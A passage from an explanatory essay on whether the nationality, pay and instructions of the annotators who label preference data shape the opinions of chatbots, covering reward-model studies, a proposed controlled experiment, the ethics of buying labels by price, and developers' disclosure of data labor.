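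Only one of the four, Llama 2 Chat, learned from people's preferences. The other three (Tülu, Starling and Zephyr) learned from preferences supplied by GPT-4. Since they shifted in the same direction, a developer evidently doesn't need to hire annotators, American or otherwise, to get this result. People may still have had an indirect influence, because OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on human feedback and people wrote some of Tülu's example answers.

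Tuning also helped Americans more than others on a task that doesn't involve opinions. Ryan and colleagues gave the models transcripts of a game in which one player describes a secret word to another, and asked them to guess the word. A base model from the French company Mistral guessed correctly about 8 percent of the time whether the players were American, Nigerian or Indian. After training on example answers, its accuracy rose by 29 percentage points for American players, 20 for Nigerians and 15 for Indians. Later training on preferences changed its accuracy much less.

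### What reward models favor

A national lean might be easier to find in a reward model, which is one step closer to the annotators than the finished model is. Ryan and colleagues tested Starling's reward model on 554 questions about countries collected from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag. For each question, they had the model score 181 countries as possible answers. On average, it ranked only Morocco above the United States. For the countries that also appear in a 2017 Gallup poll of Americans, its ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with the respondents' ranking.

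GPT-4 supplied the preferences that trained the reward model, so its apparent American lean may not reflect the opinions of American annotators. The lean also didn't carry over to the chatbot, Starling, whose ranking of countries stayed close to its base model's and had little in common with the reward model's. Ryan and colleagues suggest that the tuning prompts rarely asked for opinions about countries, so the reward model had little opportunity to change Starling's. Similarly, an annotator pool could give a reward model a strong preference on marriage that never affects the chatbot, if few tuning prompts concern marriage.

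More recent work on reward models is mostly about how they fail to match people's values. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found that reward models match the opinions of several demographic groups poorly and can reward harmful stereotypes, and that prompting them to favor a particular group doesn't fully solve this. *EVALUESTEER* (2025) tests whether reward models can adapt to a user's values. It uses the Inglehart–Welzel map because the map's two axes explain 70 to 75 percent of the variation in values between cultures. At least a quarter of the variation is left unexplained, so an imprint limited to one subject, such as asking an aunt to mediate, might barely change a model's position on the map.

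Reward models also inherit preferences from their base models. After Christian and colleagues found that Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models scored different words highest, they trained their own from both bases on identical preference data. With 77,000 preference pairs, the difference narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. The Llama and Gemma versions came close together only with roughly 100,000 pairs, and a version based on a third model, Qwen, remained different even then. The experiments measured preferences for words about achievement and relationships, not national opinions. If opinions behave similarly, a small set of labels from Nairobi or Ohio would leave many of the base model's leanings in place.

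### Comparing the models with their annotators

OpenAI's early models are the best-known case in which many annotators were Asian and the model's answers leaned Western. Santurkar and colleagues observed that the American groups whose opinions were closest to those of OpenAI's tuned models "line up" with the InstructGPT contractors, who were mostly young, Southeast Asian or White, and college-educated. They also warned that they couldn't infer the views of the people who trained OpenAI's commercial models, because OpenAI had not disclosed who those people were.

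The match is weaker than it sounds. The Pew polls cover only people in the United States, so they can show which Americans a model resembles but not whether it resembles Filipinos. Education does fit, but religion fits less well. The tuned models' answers were closer to those of nonreligious Americans than to those of Muslims, while about a fifth of the surveyed contractors came from Bangladesh, which is mostly Muslim. (The contractors' own religion is unknown, and American Muslims may not think like Bangladeshis.)

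Both the base models and the tuned models represented older Americans poorly. This suggests that young annotators were not the main reason, although OpenAI's survey found almost no contractors over 65.

Most of Anthropic's early preference labels came from the United States, and Lodoen and Orchard describe its annotators as largely white. Claude gave Western-leaning answers, but so did OpenAI's models. If annotators' nationality strongly influenced a model's opinions, we would expect the two companies' models to lean in noticeably different directions. The comparison is rough, because different teams tested the models with different questions, and it can't rule out a small influence.

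Llama 2 is a more speculative test, because Chooi inferred without documents that Nigerians helped to tune it. Tuning moved the model closer to American opinion relative to Nigerian opinion, so if Nigerians did take part, their opinions had no visible effect on the overall direction. Without them, the model might have moved even further in that direction.

### Where the Western lean could come from

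Pretraining text can't easily explain the shift by itself, because the base models in Ryan and colleagues' study had already been trained on it and were closer to Nigerian opinion than to American. But the text may have supplied the opinions that tuning brought out. A base model can continue a sermon, a political rant or a civil servant's memo, and tuning teaches it to answer like a helpful professional. The people who write that way in the pretraining text may mostly be educated Westerners.

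The example answers probably matter more than the preference labels. Bhatia and colleagues trained the same base models on two popular sets of examples, and the resulting models expressed different opinions on immigration. One set, WildChat, consists of real users' conversations with an OpenAI chatbot. The other, Alpaca, is synthetic. WildChat raised the share of neutral answers from a small Llama model by 38 percentage points, with most of the increase in the first tenth of training. Alpaca hardly changed that share but raised support for immigration by 15 points. The people who compiled these datasets were trying to teach models to follow instructions, not to hold particular views on immigration.

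Chatbots wrote the answers in WildChat, so a developer who trains a model on it copies an earlier chatbot's positions along with its helpfulness. A Western lean could pass this way from one company's model to another's. Annotators may have influenced the first model, but hiring different annotators for a later model would do little to remove the lean.

Smart and colleagues argue that labeling instructions impose the client's categories. If so, the instructions could also lead an Asian annotator pool to give Western answers. Testing the finished model's opinions can't show whether the annotators were following instructions or sincerely shared the views of the client's researchers.

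Annotators may not hold the typical opinions of their countries. A young Filipino graduate who works online in English may agree with American graduates on many subjects where she disagrees with older, rural Filipinos. If so, a model could strongly reflect its annotators' opinions and still be very different from their national averages. Researchers could partly check this by comparing models' answers with survey answers from young graduates in Manila or Dhaka, instead of from everyone in the Philippines or Bangladesh.

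### How far to trust the answers

The tests may be unreliable. Christian and colleagues note that researchers disagree about how stable models' preferences are. However, Santurkar and colleagues got similar results when they changed the prompt's format and the order of the answers, and Daryani and colleagues cite a study in which rewording hardly changed a model's estimates of survey results. Even so, a model that answers a multiple-choice question consistently may not express the same opinion in conversation. Asked for advice about a marriage, a chatbot writes several paragraphs and may avoid taking sides, whereas in the survey it has to choose an answer. In Santurkar and colleagues' test, OpenAI's and AI21's models rarely declined to answer, even though developers encourage tuned models not to take positions on contentious issues.

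A model's answers may also not fit together the way a person's do. In *Large language models can replicate cross-cultural differences in personality* (Niszczota, Janczak and Misiak, 2025), GPT-4 took a ten-question personality test thousands of times, answering as an American or a South Korean. It reproduced the direction of all five known differences between the two nationalities, but its scores were higher than real people's and varied much less. People who score high on one of the test's two emotional stability questions tend to score high on the other. On a scale where 1 means perfect consistency between the two, real Americans scored 0.73 and the simulated Americans scored 0.19.

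Niszczota and colleagues suggest that RLHF may have raised the scores for both nationalities by making the model more agreeable. Similarly, a model that has learned to sound pleasant might choose tolerant answers about neighbors and foreigners in a values survey, and so be placed near Sweden on the map even if none of its annotators held Swedish views. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may answer more coherently.

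### An experiment that would isolate the annotators

The opinion tests above mostly compare models that differ in several ways at once: base model, example answers, instructions, training method and annotators. Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that they used models other people had released and so couldn't test the effect of any single change. The student project that tuned small models on people from four countries came closer to isolating the annotators' effect, but it was very small and covered only neutral topics.

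Chooi's design for testing annotators' English would also work for opinions. Researchers would tune each copy of one model on a different pool's labels, giving every pool the same pairs and labeling instructions. A decisive version would use four pools to vary pay as well as country. For example, one pool in Kenya and one in the United States could earn $16 an hour, while a second American pool earned $8 and a second Kenyan pool earned $2. Researchers could assign people to a rate of pay at random but not to a country, so they would have to match the Kenyans and Americans on age, education and type of vendor.

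Each explanation predicts a different result:

| Main source of the model's opinions | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Annotators' own values | The Kenyan copies move towards Kenyan opinion and the American copies towards American opinion, at both rates of pay |
| Precarity | The copies from low-paid annotators differ from those from well-paid annotators in the same country |
| Labeling instructions | All four copies move in the same direction, and new instructions change that direction |
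| Pretraining text | All four copies stay close to the base model, and a different base model changes all of them |

More than one of these could be true. For instance, low pay might make Kenyan and American labels more alike because both groups are guessing what the client wants.

The choice of pairs matters as much as the choice of annotators. The two answers in an ordinary preference pair usually take the same position, so four pools could produce nearly identical models because the annotators had no values to choose between. Researchers would need one set of pairs with opposing positions to learn whether annotators' values can shape a model, and one set of ordinary pairs to learn whether they do in practice.

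The influence of annotators' views may also depend on whether the model already leans towards them. When Bhatia and colleagues trained a model directly on pairs with opposing positions, it readily strengthened a position it already favored but moved only partway towards one it didn't. If the starting model leans towards American opinion, American annotators could influence it more than Kenyans who hold their views just as firmly. Repeating the experiment with a second base model would help test this.

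Researchers would also have to know how much two models differ by chance. They could split one pool's annotators at random, tune a copy of the model on each half's labels, and check whether the difference between national pools exceeds the difference between those copies. Each pool should have many annotators. If labels from the same person have a correlation of 0.01, 100,000 labels from 40 people carry as much information as about 3,800 independent labels, while 100,000 labels from 1,000 people carry as much as about 50,000.

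At five minutes per comparison, 100,000 labels from each of the four pools would cost about $350,000 in wages, less than the half-million-dollar contract that Lambert describes. Vendors' fees and training the models would add to that. Paying Kenyans $2 an hour for work that earns others $16 would raise an ethical problem, though researchers could drop the lowest rate and still test the effect of country.

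A developer that already buys labels from vendors in two countries could try a cheaper version first. It would send both vendors the same few thousand contested pairs, with the same instructions, and train a separate reward model on each vendor's labels. If the two reward models scored new answers about marriage, religion and immigration almost identically, the developer would have little reason to pay for the full version.

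## Is buying labels by price a choice of values?

If two vendors' labels led to different advice about marriage, the developer's choice of vendor would determine which advice its chatbot gave. A developer that bought from the cheaper vendor would probably make that decision without noticing. In that sense, buying labels by price could be an unexamined choice of values.

### The argument step by step

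The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. On contested questions, the labels depend partly on who is in the annotator pool.
2. The model's behavior on those questions depends partly on the labels.
3. The developer or its vendor chose the pool by price and availability.
4. Therefore, price and availability helped decide which answers the model treats as good.

The conclusion is about cause and effect. It doesn't imply that the model's answers are bad, or that other annotators would have chosen better ones.

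The argument works only if the questions annotators disagree about are the same ones on which their labels change the model. Suppose annotators in Accra and Toronto disagree about comments on religion, and training on their labels makes a chatbot write shorter answers. The choice of annotators has affected the labels and the labels have affected the model, but the chatbot hasn't adopted anyone's view of religion. This could easily happen, because the two answers in an ordinary preference pair usually take the same position.

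Buying labels by price is a choice of values only if price also changed who did the work. If a developer would have hired the same Filipino graduates at twice the rate because of their English and experience, then price did not affect who was hired, even if the pay was very low.

Buyers seem to give little thought to who the annotators are. *The Problems with Proxies* (2024), a study of 52 people who buy data work, found that they often held "naive or unchallenged notions" of the workers. Buyers typically mentioned the people behind a dataset only to blame them for errors in it. According to Munir and colleagues, annotators are usually selected for past accuracy, speed and how rarely they disagree with others, whatever the task. A buyer could compare two vendors on those measures and never learn that their annotators see family obligations differently. CSR.dk's *The Supply Chain Risk You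 Didn’t Know About* reports that the business network BSR and the nonprofit Partnership on AI found corporate awareness of responsible sourcing "still nascent". Some buyers are more careful, as OpenAI was in choosing its InstructGPT contractors.

### From what annotators prefer to what a model should do

In the marriage example, answer B, about the trusted aunt, won 59 percent of the new vendor's labels. That result alone doesn't show that a chatbot should give that answer. As the philosopher David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century, a statement about what ought to be doesn't follow from statements about what is. The developer also needs the premise that these annotators' preferences ought to count on this question.

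A developer could defend that premise by arguing that the annotators resemble the chatbot's users, who should get answers they like. This would justify hiring Kenyans for a service in Kenya, but not for one that people mostly use in Ohio. The developer could also argue that the annotators know the subject better than other people, as a cardiologist knows heart disease, but hardly anyone has that kind of expertise on whether a daughter should defy her parents. Or it could argue that the annotators have a stake in the result. In *Reimagining Data Work*, researchers labeled news coverage of gender-related violence together with journalists and activists who work on the subject, and who therefore have both expertise and a stake.

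Price, whether low or high, isn't a good reason for a particular group of annotators to shape a model's values. Paying annotators in Texas $16 an hour doesn't give them authority over the advice that a woman in Nairobi receives. A low price doesn't count against annotators either. A Kenyan pool that a developer hired because it was cheap might be exactly the right one for Kenyan users. Similarly, a town that seated whoever asked for the smallest daily fee might get a fair jury, but it couldn't give the defendant a good reason why those twelve people should judge him.

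The developer must also decide what to do when annotators disagree. With B at 59 percent, it could train the chatbot to recommend the aunt every time, to recommend her 59 percent of the time, or to describe both options and let the user choose. The usual training method, with a weak penalty on drift, makes the chatbot recommend her almost every time, and a 59 percent majority is little justification for that.

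### Objections

It hardly matters who applies the labeling instructions where a rule determines the answer, so some people would reply that the values come from the instructions. But annotators can still differ where the rules leave the answer open. Suppose the instructions determine the answer in nine comparisons out of ten, and two pools of annotators differ by 10 points on the rest. Their labels then differ by only 1 point across the whole dataset, but by 10 points on the open questions, which may include most of those about marriage.

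The instructions also need their own justification. *Reimagining Data Work* notes that people tend to accept them as indisputable. Munir and colleagues cite evidence that AI practitioners' priorities differ from those of Black and female respondents, who put more weight on responsible AI values. A developer that writes stricter rules therefore moves the decision from the labor market to its own staff. Publishing the rules would be an improvement, since outsiders could then criticize them.

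Most annotation tasks, such as checking a drug dose, have answers that are right in every country, and the argument doesn't apply to those tasks. But some tasks look factual only to the person who designed them. A developer might treat rating how safe a street looks as ordinary image labeling, like counting cars. Munir and colleagues cite research from the Global South in which men's perceptions of street safety did not capture the risks women experienced. If two pools of annotators consistently disagree about a supposedly factual task, the developer has reason to doubt that it has one right answer.

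Another objection is that cost limits every sample, including those in opinion polls. But a pollster first decides whose opinions to measure, then spends the budget on reaching those people, and can correct for the groups she missed. A developer that accepts whatever pool the cheapest vendor supplies has no target population to compare that pool with. Including a second country need not be expensive. At the rates used earlier, splitting 100,000 comparisons evenly between Kenya and the United States would cost roughly $15,000 to $58,000 more than buying them all in Kenya, depending on American overheads.

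Buying labels by price remains an issue even though experts and language models now do much of the labeling. Experts are expensive, so developers clearly don't choose them mainly for their price, but a medical license is a much weaker reason to trust a physician on a chatbot's tone than on drug doses. Language models are the cheapest annotators, so a developer that uses them to save money is still choosing by price. Munir and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which models learn from data that earlier models validated, which would shut out new or dissenting human views. Model-written feedback has one advantage over the judgments of 40 unnamed contractors. If the model follows a written list of principles, as in Constitutional AI, the developer can publish and defend the list.

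Finally, low-cost hiring brings in people from poorer countries whom a domestic pool would leave out, and they need the income. Moving 100,000 comparisons from Nairobi to Ohio would take more than 8,000 hours of paid work away from Kenyans. This is a strong argument against withdrawing the work, but a weaker defense of how developers buy it now. An annotator who guesses what the client wants earns a wage without adding her opinion to the data. *Reimagining Data Work* discusses the risk of "participation-washing", or involving people without sharing power with them. A developer that wanted Kenyan views in its model could keep the Nairobi pool, pay its annotators better, and tell them which questions call for their own opinion.

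### Unfair treatment, poor labels and unjustified authority

Critics of low-cost annotation complain that companies treat annotators unfairly, that the labels are poor, and that the people who shape a model's values have no justified authority to do so. Critics often make these complaints together, but each can be true without the others.

GIZ's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a series of three reports from the German development agency, is mainly about how workers are treated, including precarious working conditions, management by algorithm, and outsourcing across borders. Brookings describes serious mental health effects on people who view hateful and violent material. These harms don't depend on whether annotators influence a model. A job drawing boxes around parked cars for $1.50 an hour may be unfair even if every box is perfect.

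Well-paid graduates in Texas could label very carefully and still have no special claim to decide what an AI model tells Kenyans about marriage. A representative sample of Kenyan users would have a better claim, but might label poorly if they had only a minute to read each pair of answers.

A remedy for one complaint may therefore leave the others untouched or make them worse:

| What the developer does | Treatment of annotators | Quality of labels | Authority over values |
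|---|---|---|---|
| Raises pay in the same pool | Improves | May improve where extra effort helps | No better justified |
| Moves the work from Nairobi to Texas | Kenyans lose income | May improve on American subjects | Passes to Texans, who also need a justification |
| Replaces annotators with a language model | Annotators lose income | More consistent, but with systematic bias | Passes to the model's makers and whoever wrote its principles |
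| Publishes its instructions and its reasons for choosing the pool | Unchanged | Unchanged | Open to criticism, so easier to justify |

Munir and colleagues make a related distinction with two Sanskrit terms. *Niti* is fairness through standard rules that an institution applies consistently, and *nyaya* is the removal of actual injustice. They argue that annotation systems are built around *niti*. A vendor could give every annotator the same test, instructions and rate of pay, and the resulting chatbot could still give advice that nobody can justify to its users.

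### What a buyer could do

Keeping records is probably the cheapest step. A developer could store each annotator's country, pay and time per task with their labels, then check, for instance, whether hurried annotators favored longer answers. Two templates would help. Data statements, which Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed in 2018, describe the annotators' backgrounds. CrowdWorkSheets, a 2022 template for crowdsourced datasets, also covers how the dataset's makers chose and paid annotators, and whose perspectives they sought. In a pool of 40 people, though, a combination of country, age and religion could identify someone, so the developer might have to publish only broad categories.

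Vendors already hold much of this information, but buyers may not receive it. In Partnership on AI's *Responsible Sourcing Across the Data Supply Line*, one developer complains that "there is no transparency in data labeling". Vendors want buyers to be better informed and more realistic when they set prices and terms. A developer could require the records in the contract.

Partnership on AI's *Data Enrichment Sourcing Guidelines* (2022) recommend that developers pay at least the local living wage, run a pilot before each new project, choose annotators who suit the task, test the instructions, and give annotators a way to ask questions and contest rejected work. When pay is per task, developers should use the pilot to set the rate, counting time spent on instructions, training and review. If the living wage were $4 an hour and each comparison took six minutes including that time, annotators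 should earn at least 40 cents per comparison. Developers should keep tracking completion times and raise the rate if tasks take longer than expected.

The extra cost could be modest. If OpenAI had doubled a $2 wage at Sama and the vendor's other costs had stayed the same, Sama's hourly rate would have risen from $12.50 to $14.50, or 16 percent. According to Partnership on AI's *AI is powered by data enrichment workers*, DeepMind helped develop the guidelines and adopted them throughout the organization, so a large developer evidently considered them practical. It is unclear whether the guidelines covered the GlobalLogic annotators who described rating Gemini's answers in 15 minutes.

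The guidelines would also reduce the pressure to guess, because developers following them would pay for all completed work except in obvious cases of abuse or fraud. An annotator who expected the client to reject B would no longer lose pay by choosing it. She could still lose her account, the larger loss in the earlier example, unless the vendor also stopped holding such choices against her. Guaranteed pay might make some annotators less careful, as it did in Ho and colleagues' spelling experiment.

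But a developer could follow the living-wage rule and still send all its work to the country with the lowest living wage. The guidelines do recommend matching annotators' cultural background, age or location to the task where relevant, but a developer that thinks of preference labels as a uniform product will find it difficult to recognize when these factors are relevant.

The developer could test whether two pools of annotators differ by sending the same contested pairs to both. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point gap like the one in the marriage example, it would need about 390 independent labels from each pool. If each annotator supplied 20 labels with a correlation of 0.01, it would need about 460 labels from 23 people in each pool. At $1.33 per comparison, wages for both pools would cost about $1,200 for one subject and $12,000 for ten, which is about 2.5 percent of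 the half-million-dollar contract that Lambert describes. If the pools did differ, the developer would still need a reason to follow one of them.

The developer could also keep the disagreement in the data instead of reducing it to one label. Munir and colleagues describe models that learn to predict how different annotators would judge an item, and methods that use annotators' written reasons to separate real agreement from careless answers. This requires several labels for each pair. At Sama's rate, five labels for each of 100,000 pairs would cost about $521,000, compared with $104,000 for one label each. Collecting five labels for only the most contested tenth would add about $42,000. A chatbot trained on such data could tell the user that people disagree about involving an aunt, and explain why.

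For some subjects, a developer could work directly with people who know them well. The workshops in *Reimagining Data Work* brought journalists and activists together to discuss the labels, starting in English, Spanish and Portuguese. They still had to limit how much context to consider and work towards what the paper calls a "tactical consensus". The researchers also found it hard to acknowledge people's labor materially without making the relationship feel transactional. Workshops would be a slow way to produce 100,000 preference labels, but they could be a good way for a developer to write instructions for a contested subject before paying other annotators to apply them.

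### What developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by Stanford researchers, scores AI developers on the information they make public. One criterion in its early editions was whether a developer disclosed the wages it paid for data labor. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, 2024) listed data labor among the subjects on which most or all developers remained opaque.

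Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. One indicator asks how a developer pays the people behind its five largest sources of human-made data, where they live, and what labor protections they have. Another asks what instructions they received. Both belong to a group of 12 indicators on data acquisition, which also covers web crawling, licensed data and synthetic data:

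| Company | Data acquisition indicators met, out of 12 | Who prepared the report |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 12 | The company |
| AI21 Labs | 11 | The company |
| Writer | 7 | The company |
| Google, Meta | 4 each | The companies |
| Anthropic | 3 | The Index team |
| Amazon | 2 | The company |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | 2 each | The Index team |
| OpenAI | 1 | The company |
| Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | 0 | The Index team |

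The three companies with no points didn't disclose enough about either their annotators' pay and location or the annotators' instructions to get credit. OpenAI met at most one of those two indicators. Even a full score doesn't guarantee that readers can find out what annotators earned. The Index usually gives credit to a developer that explains that a contract forbids disclosure. It also gives credit to one that says it lacks the information and names the company that has it, so a developer that leaves wages to its vendor could probably earn the point without disclosing them.

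The average total score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Much of the drop could come from changes to the Index, which made several indicators stricter and left only nine unchanged. But Wan and colleagues also found that some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to share. Meta, for example, no longer disclosed its instructions for creating data, which outsiders would need to tell the client's values from the annotators'. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74 percent the year before to 30 percent.

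Developers give reasons for withholding such information. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic said the information is proprietary. Google argued that details about training data and how it acquires that data could help people poison it. Naming a vendor might conceivably help someone do that, but it is hard to see how publishing annotators' countries and hourly pay would.

The three companies with the highest scores all sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers have more reason to ask where a model's data came from because they take on some of its risks when they build it into their own products. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice about her marriage has no contract to negotiate. None of the 100 indicators covers a developer's reasons for choosing its annotators.
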